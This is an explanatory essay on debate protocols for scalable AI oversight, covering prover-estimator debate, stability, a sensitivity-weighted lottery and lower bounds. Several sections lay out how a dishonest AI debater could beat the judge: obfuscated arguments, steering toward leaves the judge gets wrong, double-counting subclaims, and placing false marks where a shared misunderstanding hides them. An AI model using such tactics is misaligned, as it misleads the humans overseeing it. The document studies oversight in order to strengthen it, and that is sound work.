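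He can't do better than this. If eight studies each have a 1% chance of error, the expected number of wrong studies is 0.08, and the conclusion fails only if at least two are wrong. The chance of failure is therefore at most 0.04, which makes ρ equal to 4. Li and colleagues get the same figure for a large literature in which two thirds of the papers support a claim, because a quarter of the supporting papers would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

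Under AND, one false subclaim makes the conclusion false. With ten true subclaims, the challenger can give each a 1% chance of being the only false one, which gives the conclusion a 10% chance of being false. So ρ equals the number of subclaims. A majority vote can be even more fragile. If 50 of 99 papers support a claim, an error in any one of those 50 overturns it, and ρ is 50.

### The correction of July 2026

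The 2026 revision corrects an error in the first preprint's definition of stability. The old definition limited the error in each conditional probability, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims, and required ρ to be less than 1. The new definition limits the error in each subclaim's overall probability.

The old limit excluded linked errors like those in the four pairs. The challenger says that if one study in a pair is wrong, its partner is certainly wrong too. That conditional probability is off by 100 percentage points, although the partner's overall probability is off by only one. If no conditional probability may be off by more than one point, the chance that at least two of the eight studies are wrong is at most about 0.27%. The argument from twelve studies then appears to have a ρ of about 0.27, but a challenger who links his errors can do about fifteen times as much damage.

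Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any argument that could fail, because the challenger can always choose a set of errors that would overturn the conclusion and assign a 1% chance to all of them occurring together. The revision also shows that ρ equals fractional block sensitivity, a quantity that computer scientists already used and that Li and colleagues later built into a selection rule.

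### What an honest defender can count on

Under the completeness result, an honest defender of a true answer earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however much computing power the challenger has. This requires that, on all but a small share of questions, her argument is ρ-stable at every level and she can answer every claim in it correctly. In each round she picks the subclaim whose probability is furthest from the truth.

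Suppose a true claim rests on twelve studies, eight of them favourable, and that each study rests in the same way on twelve simple facts. There are two rounds before the final one, and *r* is 1/4. The challenger can tell the truth from the start, or say that the claim has only a 20% chance of being true and later return to the truth:

| When the challenger tells the truth | Starting reward | Later rewards | Defender's total |
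|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.016 | 0 | 0.016 |
| When he forecasts the studies | 0.003 | 1/16 × 0.8 = 0.05 | 0.053 |
| When he forecasts the facts | 0.003 | 1/4 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.053 |
| Never | 0.003 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.053 |

To defend his 20% figure without contradicting himself, the estimator has to give each favourable study a 20% chance of being wrong. To defend that, he has to give each true fact a 5% chance of being false. In the final round, the judge finds that the fact the prover picked is true. The estimator's error shrinks by a factor of four each time, but the points at stake grow by the same factor. Lying reduces the prover's starting reward by 0.0125 but loses the estimator 0.05 later, so he does best by telling the truth.

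### What a dishonest defender can gain

The soundness result holds even if the defender's argument is unstable or obfuscated. For any strategy she might use, there is a challenger who keeps her average payoff at or below

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the challenger can make smaller by using more computation. If she always lies, she earns at most η on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could therefore judge whether training had worked from the defender's average payoff. It can come close to the honest level only if nearly all her answers are right.

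The proof requires the challenger only to avoid errors that the defender could predict, not to determine which subclaims are true. For example, a weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning, whether the sky looks dry or wet, makes errors that anyone can predict by looking at the sky. If he takes the sky into account, someone with no other information can no longer tell on which days his forecast is too low.

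The proof constructs such forecasts by starting with arbitrary probabilities and correcting them repeatedly. Each correction removes a pattern that the defender could use, on average, to tell the true answers apart from answers drawn from the forecast. The number of corrections has a fixed limit, so the resulting strategy is not too large. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so developers cannot run the procedure. The theorem shows that a good challenger exists, and ordinary training would have to find one.

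The limit on his size is also less modest than the paper's description of "comparable" computational effort may suggest. In the revised proof it grows in proportion to

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where *n* is the length of the question, and each step of the challenger's work may involve running a copy of the defender. The factor 2^(3q) arises because his forecast covers every combination of answers, and *q* subclaims have 2^q of them. Leaving out everything except q × 2^(3q), four subclaims give about 16,000, ten give about 11 billion and twelve give about 820 billion. Each additional subclaim multiplies the figure by more than eight. The result therefore applies only if every list is short, however long the whole argument is.

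The margin increases the work required. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest defender is guaranteed only 1/4,096. If η is a tenth of that, 1/η² is about 1.7 billion. These are upper limits from a proof. A trained model might forecast well enough with far less work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

### Leader and follower

The proof builds the challenger's strategy to respond to one particular defender, so the defender's strategy has to be fixed first. Game theorists model this with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and gives the best reply. The leader anticipates that reply and chooses the strategy that gives her the best result.

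The defender commits to a strategy first, and the challenger responds to it. If she commits to lying about many questions, the challenger will find forecasts that fit that strategy, and her average payoff will be lower than if she had been honest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in every approximate equilibrium of this kind, the defender answers all but a small share of questions correctly, provided that stable arguments exist and she can answer the claims in them.

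Because both models change at the same time during training, the paper recommends updating the challenger several times for every update of the defender. The defender then learns from debates in which the challenger has already adapted to her. If he lags behind, she may earn points for lies whose probability he has not yet learned to estimate correctly. Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, later called a guarantee that depends on this adaptation much weaker than one in which honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. They said the stronger guarantee is also easier to train for.

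### True arguments that the protocol rejects

If a challenger is allowed to spread his doubt across ten subclaims, a set with one hidden flaw can look the same to him as a set with none. Suppose the rules set ρ at 4, but an honest defender's argument has two levels of ten subclaims joined by AND. The challenger assigns her true claim a probability of 0, each subclaim 0.9 and each leaf 0.99. These probabilities are consistent with one another, and she gains only 0.01 when the judge confirms a leaf. She would have received 1/64, or about 0.016, if he had told the truth, so he does better by lying. With five levels, his lie leaves her with 0.00001 instead of 0.00024.

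The rules could instead set ρ at 10, which would make the argument stable enough to qualify. But the honest defender would then be guaranteed only a thousandth of the reward with two levels and a millionth with five. If an argument of a million steps is split in half twenty times, ρ is only 2 in each round, and the defender is guaranteed about one two-millionth of the reward. So the guaranteed reward for a long AND argument shrinks about as fast as the chance that a challenger who guesses will find a flaw in it.

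The benefit comes when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims. With twelve studies at each of five levels, there are about 249,000 leaves, but the honest defender is guaranteed 1/4,096 of the reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a larger guaranteed reward matters for training because it lets developers see a useful difference between honest and dishonest play in fewer debates.

Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of a fragile argument, one whose conclusion depends on many uncertain human judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues draw a similar comparison with scientific reviews, in which researchers often drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. This reasoning is persuasive for reviews of research, but less so for a mathematical proof or an argument that a pull request is safe, where every step may have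 to be right and can be checked precisely.

The 2025 work describes a way to make fragile arguments stable. If people can find enough independent evidence for each claim the judge has to decide, they can replace that claim with a majority vote over the evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving trace the idea to John von Neumann, who used majority votes to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They also warn that a judge may not be able to tell whether three pieces of evidence are independent.

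Under the corrected definition, adding evidence can make the problem worse by raising ρ. Suppose each of ten subclaims under AND rests on a majority of five pieces of evidence. The challenger can say that one subclaim, drawn at random, fails because three of its five pieces are wrong together. Each piece then has a 6% chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is certainly false. Without the extra evidence, the challenger needed an error of 10% on each subclaim, so the majority votes have raised ρ from 10 to about 17. The evidence may in fact be independent, but the defender can challenge only one piece at a time, and the challenger's error on any one piece is small. Majority votes help when the conclusion can still hold after several claims fail, as with the twelve studies.

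### Guarantees on average

Even when the protocol works as intended, a single debate is a poor guide to who was right. In the example of ten subclaims with one hidden flaw, the defender of the false claim finishes ahead in nine debates out of ten and loses her gains in the tenth. A developer training a model can average over many debates, but someone checking whether one particular pull request is safe cannot.

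Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the payoff is correlated with the truth, but that they do not show the judge can tell which debater is right on every question. They believed an average-case analysis was necessary. Li and colleagues have since proved guarantees for individual questions under the same stability condition, so that belief now looks mistaken for this class of problems.

The average is also over a particular set of questions, so a defender who is right about 99% of them satisfies the theorem even if the remaining 1% are all about the same subject. The final round also assumes that the judge evaluates the last claim correctly.

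### How much the result should change minds

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive debate. She also found the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment.

Jacob Pfau, who works with Irving at the UK AI Security Institute, asked Barnes why. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case most other people who knew about the problem should still learn a lot from the paper. Or she might doubt that the challengers in the proof were small enough to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem. She said the difficulty was ignoring obfuscated arguments without also rejecting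 honest ones, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original report.

The theorem supports her on this point. Stable arguments are largely the same as the small or robust ones that she and Christiano had already thought a judge could trust. Prover-estimator debate adds a precise definition of these arguments and a proof that a challenger can avoid losing to any other argument without finding its flaw. It doesn't help an honest defender whose only argument is a long chain.

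Barnes also objected that the stability condition was very strong, since it required the error in a conclusion to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That would exclude every proof in which all steps must be correct. She was describing the first definition. The corrected one allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ in each round, so a short AND argument can qualify, but her objection still applies to long ones because the guaranteed reward shrinks so quickly.

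She saw two ways debate might still overcome the problem. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because debaters who know something can usually find a compact and stable argument for it. She wrote that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that detects when the debaters would easily have found a flaw if there had been one. A judge could then trust some long, fragile arguments, such as the proof behind the primality test.

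Pfau suggested measuring how often stable arguments exist. In his proposed test, two debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Both can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the judge could not settle the dispute by checking its logic. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

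## A lottery weighted by sensitivity

In prover-estimator debate, the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw, but he has to supply probabilities that the defender cannot exploit, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate them. In October 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a protocol in which he never has to estimate how likely a subclaim is to be true. Instead, he calculates how easily a few wrong answers could overturn the defender's conclusion. If it is too easy, he wins immediately. Otherwise, he draws the next subclaim from a lottery whose odds depend only on the defender's answers and the rule for combining them.

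### One round

The parties agree beforehand on the rule for combining subclaims, the number of levels *d* and a limit ρ on how sensitive an argument may be. The defender answers the main question yes or no. Each round then goes as follows:

1. She lists her subclaims and marks each of them true or false. Combined under the agreed rule, her marks must give the answer she is defending, or she loses.
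2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to her marks. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
3. If it is not, he draws one subclaim from the lottery. In the next round she has to defend the mark she gave it.

After *d* rounds, the judge decides the last subclaim, and the defender wins if the judge agrees with her mark. She commits to every mark before the draw, so she cannot adjust them to suit the subclaim drawn.

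### Sets of marks that overturn the conclusion

The measure in step 2 is fractional block sensitivity. A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing the marks on all its subclaims, and no others, reverses the conclusion.

Suppose the defender claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and the agreed rule requires most of the 99 published papers on the subject to support it. She marks 66 papers as sound and supportive and the other 33 as not. Reversing 17 of the 66 marks leaves 49, one short of a majority, so any 17 of those 66 papers form a sensitive block, and no smaller set does.

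Ordinary block sensitivity is the largest number of sensitive blocks that fit on the list without overlapping. Three blocks of 17 take up 51 of the 66 papers, and the 15 left over are too few for a fourth, so the answer here is 3. The fractional version lets blocks overlap. Each sensitive block *B* gets a weight w_B, and the weights of all the blocks that contain a given subclaim may add up to no more than 1. The sensitivity is the largest total that these limits allow:

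maximise Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B

subject to w_B ≥ 0, and Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain subclaim i, for every i

If every set of 17 supporting papers gets the same weight, the total comes to 66/17, or about 3.9.

The idea comes from research on how much of a list a computer has to read to know the result of a calculation on it. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit it to Tal and, independently, to Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan. Both found that fractional block sensitivity equals, up to a constant factor, a quantity that Scott Aaronson had defined earlier. Aaronson's quantity is the average number of entries a checker has to look up in a real list to test a supposed copy of it. The checker must always accept a perfect copy, and must reject at least half the time if the real list gives a different result from the copy. The challenger is in a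 similar position, since he has the defender's marks and wants to know whether the true answers lead to the same conclusion.

### How the weights become odds

The maximisation above is a linear program, and every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimum. In this case, the dual puts weights on subclaims instead of blocks:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i

subject to t_i ≥ 0, and Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims in B, for every sensitive block B

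For the 99 papers, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the others get 0. Any 17 supporting papers then weigh exactly 1, and the total is again 66/17. To turn the weights into odds, the challenger divides each one by the total:

p_i = t_i / Σ t_j

Each supporting paper therefore has a 1 in 66 chance of being drawn. He never draws a paper that the defender marked as unsupportive, because an error there could only strengthen her conclusion.

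The challenger is more likely to draw subclaims that matter more to the conclusion. Suppose a drug is effective if the manufacturer's data are authentic and more than half of twelve studies support it, and the defender says that the data are authentic and eight studies are favourable. The conclusion fails if the data claim is false, or if at least two of the eight claims about favourable studies are false. The data claim therefore gets a weight of 1 and each favourable study gets 1/2, for a total of 5. The challenger draws the data claim one time in five and each favourable study one time in ten. Whether the defender lied about the data or about two studies, the challenger has a 20% chance of drawing a lie. If the challenger chose evenly among the nine claims the defender marked true, the chance of drawing a false data claim would be only 11%.

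A liar could use the weights on blocks to decide where to lie. She needs enough wrong marks to change the conclusion, but wants each mark to have as small a chance of being wrong as possible. With the 99 papers, her best plan is to pick 17 of the 66 at random. Each then has a 17/66 chance of being a lie, which is also the chance that the challenger's lottery finds a lie. Because the two programs have the same optimum, she cannot reduce his chance of finding a lie below 1 divided by the sensitivity, and he cannot guarantee a higher chance.

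### Why a false answer loses

To prove that the protocol catches false answers, suppose the defender's answer to the current claim is wrong. Her marks combine to give that answer, but the true answers to her subclaims combine to give the right one, so at least one mark is wrong. Reversing all her wrong marks would change the conclusion. Her wrong marks therefore form a sensitive block, and the dual gives every sensitive block a total weight of at least 1.

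Her argument also passed the sensitivity check, so the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ. The challenger therefore draws a wrong mark with probability at least 1/ρ. She then has to defend a wrong answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. The probability that every one of the *d* draws lands on a wrong mark is at least

(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d)

and in that case the judge contradicts her on the last claim. If she fails one of the checks along the way, she loses sooner.

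An honest defender of a true answer always wins if her argument stays within the limit and she can correctly answer every subclaim she lists, no matter which one the challenger picks or how he picks it. But if she is right that most papers support the assumption and has misjudged one of them, she may lose when the challenger draws that paper, even though her conclusion doesn't depend on it.

### Three arguments from 99 papers

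The list of 99 papers gives very different results depending on the rule and on how many papers the defender marks as supportive:

| Defender's case | Wrong marks needed to overturn it | Sensitivity | Chance of drawing a wrong mark | Over three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rule, 66 marked true | 17 | 66/17, about 3.9 | at least 26% | about 1 in 59 |
| Majority rule, 50 marked true | 1 | 50 | at least 2% | 1 in 125,000 |
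| All 99 must be true | 1 | 99 | at least 1% | 1 in 970,299 |

Suppose each paper's soundness rests in the same way on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. The full argument then has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. With ρ set at 4, the challenger catches a false answer in at least one of every 4³ = 64 debates on average. If the debaters repeat the debate 191 times and the defender has to win every time, the challenger catches a false answer with a probability of at least 95%, provided the judge is right about every leaf. An honest defender has to answer 297 subclaims per debate, 99 in each round.

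If all 99 subclaims had to be true at every level, reaching the same 95% would take about 2.9 million debates, three times the number of leaves, so checking every leaf would be quicker.

A defender who marks 50 of the 99 papers as supportive loses at once under a limit of 4, even if all 50 are sound. The challenger need only point out that any one of the 50 could overturn the conclusion, which anyone can confirm without reading the papers. Raising the limit to 50 would allow her argument, but it would also let a liar use arguments that the challenger may catch only once in 125,000 debates. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how delicate an argument may be and how much computation is needed to check it.

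Sensitivity also depends on which answer the defender gives. In the pull request, a defender who says the merge is safe needs all four subclaims to be true, so the sensitivity is 4 and the lottery gives each subclaim an equal chance. If she says the merge is unsafe, she marks the library subclaim false and the other three true. Only her mark on the library subclaim can then change the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 1 and the challenger is certain to draw that subclaim. Under this protocol, a claim that a long list of requirements is met is therefore harder to defend than to refute, as long as the defender knows which requirement fails.

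### What the challenger no longer has to know

The protocol covers the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate but gives stronger guarantees. The earlier protocol limits what a dishonest defender can gain only on average over many questions. Here, every false answer has the same minimum chance of being exposed, whatever its subject.

The challenger's task is also easier to specify, because the lottery requires only the combining rule and the defender's marks. For a majority vote, the weights take only a few divisions to compute. The weights for an irregular rule could be much harder to compute, because the dual has a constraint for every sensitive block and a list of 99 subclaims has 2⁹⁹ subsets. In practice, then, either the rules have to be simple or the lists have to be short.

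Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the defender gains nothing by knowing more than the challenger. The lottery's guarantee holds however much the defender knows or can compute. She may know exactly which papers are unsound, but she has to mark the list before the draw and cannot influence the draw after that.

Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that each does best by following the rules whatever the other does. This is true for an honest defender of a true answer, who always wins. For the challenger, it is true only in the sense that enough repeated debates will almost certainly expose a false answer. In a single debate, a challenger who knows that the library subclaim is false would do better to pick it than to use the lottery. Letting him pick would not hurt an honest defender in the model, because she wins whichever subclaim he chooses.

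### Whether the lottery needs a second AI

A challenger who only solves a linear program and draws a random number does not have to be an AI system. Developers could use a short piece of software instead. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) argue in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that if a debate works whenever the challenger follows a known strategy, the judge's side can carry out that strategy itself and question the defender alone. They use this argument to prove that some claims about confidential data cannot be checked privately, even with a second debater. The argument has little practical use when the challenger has to find a bug in a large program, because the judge's side would then have to find the bug itself.

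This would remove a common objection to debate. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) argue that it may be unrealistic to assume that two AI systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They study a single AI that must convince a checker about a computation that relies on outside answers, such as human judgments. The checker can look up a small sample of these answers if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small fraction of the answers change.

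According to Li and colleagues, this kind of robustness is a special case of low sensitivity at a single step, the case where every answer gets the same weight. The lottery can do better by using unequal weights. If the challenger drew from all 99 papers instead of the 66 marked as supportive, his guaranteed chance of finding a wrong mark would fall from 26% to 17%.

In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) made the single-AI approach more efficient with a technique resembling cross-examination. The checker returns the AI to a saved state before each question, so that no answer can depend on the other questions. They tried the method on programs that called an image classifier up to 67 million times. The checker looked up a median of about 76 of the classifier's answers, with at most about one chance in a trillion of accepting a wrong result. The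 experiments tested the software but did not test AI systems trained to argue.

Unlike recursive debate, these methods require the whole computation to be laid out in advance and an honest AI to run through all of it. In the protocol by Li and colleagues, the defender writes out only the lists that the debate reaches. A second AI could still help in that protocol by going straight to a flaw it knows about and by noticing when something is missing from a list.

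### A limit on any such protocol

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. They imagine a checker who sees the entire tree of subclaims, may question the defender freely and looks up the truth of at most *m* leaves. If every step in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the truth about the leaves, needs

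m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

The proof extends the liar's plan for hiding errors to the whole tree. Sensitivities multiply from one level to the next, so the whole tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ^d. There must then be a set of leaves that would reverse the main answer if changed, but the checker looks at at least one of them with probability no more than m/ρ^d. If it looks at none of them, it can't tell the original tree from the changed one.

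A checker needs at least 47 look-ups to be right 90% of the time about the three-level majority argument when 66 of the 99 top-level subclaims are true. The lottery reaches the same accuracy with 134 debates, and the judge answers one question in each. If all 99 subclaims have to be true at every level, the minimum rises to about 776,000 look-ups.

The bound applies to the total number of look-ups by the challenger and the judge, so the theorem only rules out saving effort for both at once. Doubly-efficient debate, in which the defender writes out every step, can settle the same argument with a single question to the human judge. This is consistent with the bound because the challenger still has to work through the leaves to find the one worth asking about.

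The bound also assumes that the leaves contain different questions and that each answer can be learned only by looking it up. If 99 leaves contained the same question, one look-up would settle them all. Answers are often related in ways that a knowledgeable debater can use. For example, the challenger in the factoring debate knows from a quick test that the number is composite, without looking up any of the defender's leaves. The bound therefore applies to checking a particular tree of claims when nothing else is known about them. A different argument for the same answer may take far less work to check.

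Brown-Cohen and colleagues asked whether debate needs stable arguments. For trees of unrelated leaves and a judge who can only answer queries, the bound suggests that it does. Li and colleagues see two possible ways around the bound. A protocol might use the challenger's ability to solve the same problems as the defender, or it might rely on known structure in the judge's answers. In an example of such structure from Chen and colleagues, the answers follow a polynomial of low degree, a formula built from a limited number of multiplications, and the checker needs only one look-up. Nobody has shown that human judgments follow such a pattern, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read a person's judgment like computer code.

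### Long chains and agreed rules

The lottery does not help find a flaw when every step of a long argument has to be right. If the defender splits a million-step argument in half twenty times, the challenger is no more likely to reach a single flaw than by picking a step at random. Obfuscated arguments and honest proofs with this structure either exceed the sensitivity limit or need an impractical number of debates.

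The protocol also depends heavily on the rule for combining subclaims. If a defender could use a majority vote to combine 99 requirements that must all be met, she could mark 33 of them false and the judge's side would still accept her conclusion. The parties therefore have to agree on the rule before the debate and reject lists of subclaims that don't fit it.

Even with the right rule, she could influence the result by choosing what counts as a separate subclaim. Suppose 50 of the 99 papers appear to support her, and she lists each of those twice, once as a preprint and once as a journal article. She now has 100 supportive entries out of 149. Someone would have to reverse 26 of them to change the conclusion, so the sensitivity falls from 50 to about 3.8, which is below a limit of 4. If one of the 50 papers is unsound, most of the literature no longer supports her, but she can honestly mark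 both of its entries false and still have 98 out of 149. Every mark on her list is then correct, so the lottery can't expose a false one. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the parties accept a list only if correct marks lead to the correct conclusion, so someone has to notice the double counting.

Li and colleagues did not train or test any AI systems with the protocol. They argue that it should be easier to train for than prover-estimator debate because its guarantee is stronger. In the three-level example, that guarantee still allows a liar to win 63 debates out of 64, so training would have to work with a rare penalty or run many debates on each question.

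## Steering toward claims the judge gets wrong

The guarantees for prover-estimator debate and the lottery do not cover a judge's mistakes, because Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. define the correct answer to a leaf as whatever the judge answers. Their theorems are therefore about the conclusion that would follow if the judge answered every leaf. If the judge is wrong about some leaves, a debater who can influence which leaf the judge sees has a reason to look for those.

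Systematic errors are more useful to such a debater than random ones, because she can only plan around errors she can predict. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets random errors aside because they should average out over many training debates. It focuses on systematic errors, for example on claims that play on people's biases or emotions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, also warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors.

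### Three disputed claims

A made-up example shows how much the choice of claim can matter. Suppose the challenger in the pull request debate is honest and is right on all three points in dispute: which version of the library the live servers run, whether the new code needs the missing feature, and whether the payment system's error handling would make up for its absence. The judge wrongly sides with the defender 5% of the time on the version, 10% on the feature and 40% on the error handling. Both debaters know these rates, and the judge's ruling on one claim decides the debate.

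| Who picks the claim | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest challenger | 5% |
| A random draw with equal chances | 18.3% |
| A coin toss between the two debaters' picks | 22.5% |
| The dishonest defender | 40% |

The coin toss depends on the challenger knowing which claims the judge finds easy. If he can't tell, his pick is no better than a random draw, and 29% of verdicts under the toss are wrong.

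Whether drawing a claim at random produces fewer wrong verdicts than tossing a coin to decide which debater chooses depends on the list of claims. If the judge errs 5% of the time on nineteen claims and 40% on one, the draw gives about 7% wrong verdicts and the toss gives 22.5%. If the judge errs 40% of the time on nineteen claims and 5% on one, the draw gives about 38% and the toss still gives 22.5%. The draw therefore works well when confusing claims are rare, but the toss works better when they are common and the honest debater knows of a clear one.

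Whether adding judges helps depends on how many people the claim misleads. If 40% of people would get the error-handling claim wrong, a majority of 101 independent judges would get it wrong only about 2% of the time. But if 60% would get it wrong, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time. Irving draws the same distinction in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the UK AI Security Institute. Repeating a question enough times can overcome random noise, but avoiding a systematic error requires asking different questions.

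### Deeper debates

Suppose every claim splits into two, the debate goes down five levels, and a coin toss at each level decides which debater picks the branch. This gives 32 leaves. The judge always sides with the dishonest debater on "bad" leaves and is always right about the others. Both debaters know which leaves are bad.

If only one leaf is bad, the dishonest debater has to win all five tosses to reach it, which happens one time in 32. If every pair of leaves at the final step contains a bad one, she only has to win the last toss, so she succeeds half the time.

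With two branches, the coin toss gives the same result as picking a leaf at random. Let *x* and *y* be her chances of success in the two branches. She picks the branch with the higher chance and the honest debater picks the other, so her overall chance is (x + y)/2, the same as if nobody chose. With longer lists, the two rules come apart:

| Subclaims per level | Bad leaves | Coin toss | Random draw |
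|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 32 | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 16 of 32, one in each last pair | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 1 of 100,000 | 3.1% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 10,000 of 100,000, one in each last group | 50% | 10% |

In all four cases, a dishonest debater who makes every choice always reaches a bad leaf, and an honest one never does. But whoever writes the lists also has a lot of influence. A dishonest defender who manages to include one confusing claim in every final pair raises her chance of reaching a bad leaf from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2, even if she never chooses which claim is disputed.

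### When no leaf is easy

An honest debater who can choose freely still needs at least one claim the judge will get right. The honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano published about physics problems suggest that he may not have one. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

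The logarithmic score shows why the judge has to be so sure. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% probability of being true and the dishonest one gives it 96%. The honest debater scores about 0.04 points more if the claim is true and about 3.7 points less if it is false. A judge who compares their expected scores will favour the honest debater only if at least 98.9% sure that the claim is true.

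Small disagreements of this kind can add up. If a conclusion depends on thirty claims all being true, and a debater gives each an independent 96% chance, the conclusion has only a 29% chance by that debater's estimate. No selection rule can then lead the debate to a leaf where the debaters clearly disagree.

Barnes and Christiano also describe an honest argument about three icebergs, which already had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a leaf. They expected the honest debater to lose if the judge ruled on claim 9. He would have to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from water and air. They admitted that they had not thought hard about which Wikipedia quotations he could use to support the claim as it stood.

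No judge ruled on these arguments, so they show only how difficult the writers found the leaves. But the writers knew the physics and were trying to write good arguments. A dishonest debater who could choose the leaf would have gone straight to claim 9.

### Predicting the judge in prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the judge's ruling carries the largest reward, and the defender can steer toward a leaf claim that the judge will get wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic errors in human input among the problems that future protocols should address.

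Suppose she reaches a false leaf that the judge accepts one time in a thousand. The challenger knows it is false and gives it a probability of zero, and she says this is too low. She earns 1 point if the judge accepts the leaf and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.001. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, an honest defender is guaranteed an average of only about 0.00024 for the whole debate, so she averages about four times as much from even this rare mistake.

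The challenger can remove the defender's gain by forecasting 0.1%, the chance that the judge will accept the leaf. He then does best by predicting the judge's decision instead of the truth. This makes little difference if the judge is nearly always right. But if the judge would accept the false leaf every time, the challenger's best forecast is 100%. If the other subclaims are true, he also has to forecast that the claim above it is true. The defender then collects the starting reward for a false answer.

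Although the defender picks the subclaim, a dishonest challenger can also take advantage of the judge's errors by choosing which of his forecasts will be false. Suppose the merge is safe, all four subclaims are leaves, and the judge would wrongly reject one of them. The challenger gives that subclaim no chance of being true and the other three a 100% chance, which implies that the merge has no chance of being safe. The defender gains nothing by picking any of those three, since his forecasts for them are right, and if she picks the fourth, the judge will wrongly agree with him.

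### What the lottery leaves exposed

In Li and colleagues' lottery, the defender cannot influence the draw, but she writes the list. If she falsely claims that a majority of 99 papers support her and marks 66 as supportive, at least 17 of those marks must be wrong. If she can find 17 papers whose flaws the judge will overlook, the challenger may draw one of them and still lose.

In the three-level version, she needs 17 wrong marks on each list she defends falsely, so the judge has to overlook 17³ = 4,913 false leaves out of 970,299, or about 0.5%. A judge who judges 99.5% of the leaves correctly could still uphold the false answer every time.

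Errors scattered at random would almost never fall on exactly those leaves, but a shared misunderstanding could put them there, for example if all the flawed papers use a statistical test that the judge wrongly considers sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues) describes tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It also warns that debate may not work for such tasks because it has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence. A sensitivity limit ensures that a false conclusion requires many wrong marks, but the judge may miss all of them because of a single misunderstanding.

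An honest defender is sure to win whichever subclaim the challenger picks only if the judge is always right. Suppose the judge would wrongly reject one of the leaves under her 66 supportive papers. If every mark leading to that leaf is also supportive, the lottery would reach it in about one of every 66³ = 287,496 debates. A dishonest challenger who knows where the leaf is can ignore the lottery and steer every debate to it. Developers can prevent this by having software make the draw.

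### Repeating the debate

The lottery exposes a liar only some of the time, so Li and colleagues repeat the debate. This also gives the judge more chances to reject an honest defender. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a true leaf in 1% of debates. If the defender has to win every one of 300 debates, her chance of losing at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Even the 191 debates needed to catch a liar 95% of the time in the three-level example would get an honest defender rejected about 85% of the time. This can happen even if the judge is consistent and always gets the same leaves wrong. If the lottery lands on one of those leaves 1% of the time, each new draw has the same 1% chance of a wrong judgment.

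Developers could allow a defender a few losses. Suppose the liar has a wrong mark drawn all the way to the leaf in one of every 64 debates, and the judge errs 1% of the time in each direction. The liar then loses about 2.5% of debates and the honest defender loses 1%. Over 900 debates, the liar loses about 23 and the honest defender about 9. If developers reject a defender after 15 losses, they reject an honest one about 4% of the time and fail to reject a liar less than 5% of the time.

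Setting that limit requires knowing the judge's error rate. If the rate is actually 1.5%, the same rule rejects an honest defender more than a third of the time. The calculation also assumes that the liar cannot put her wrong marks where the judge will miss them.

### True claims that point somewhere else

A debater can also choose among claims that the judge would get right. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which a debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The debater can prove the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

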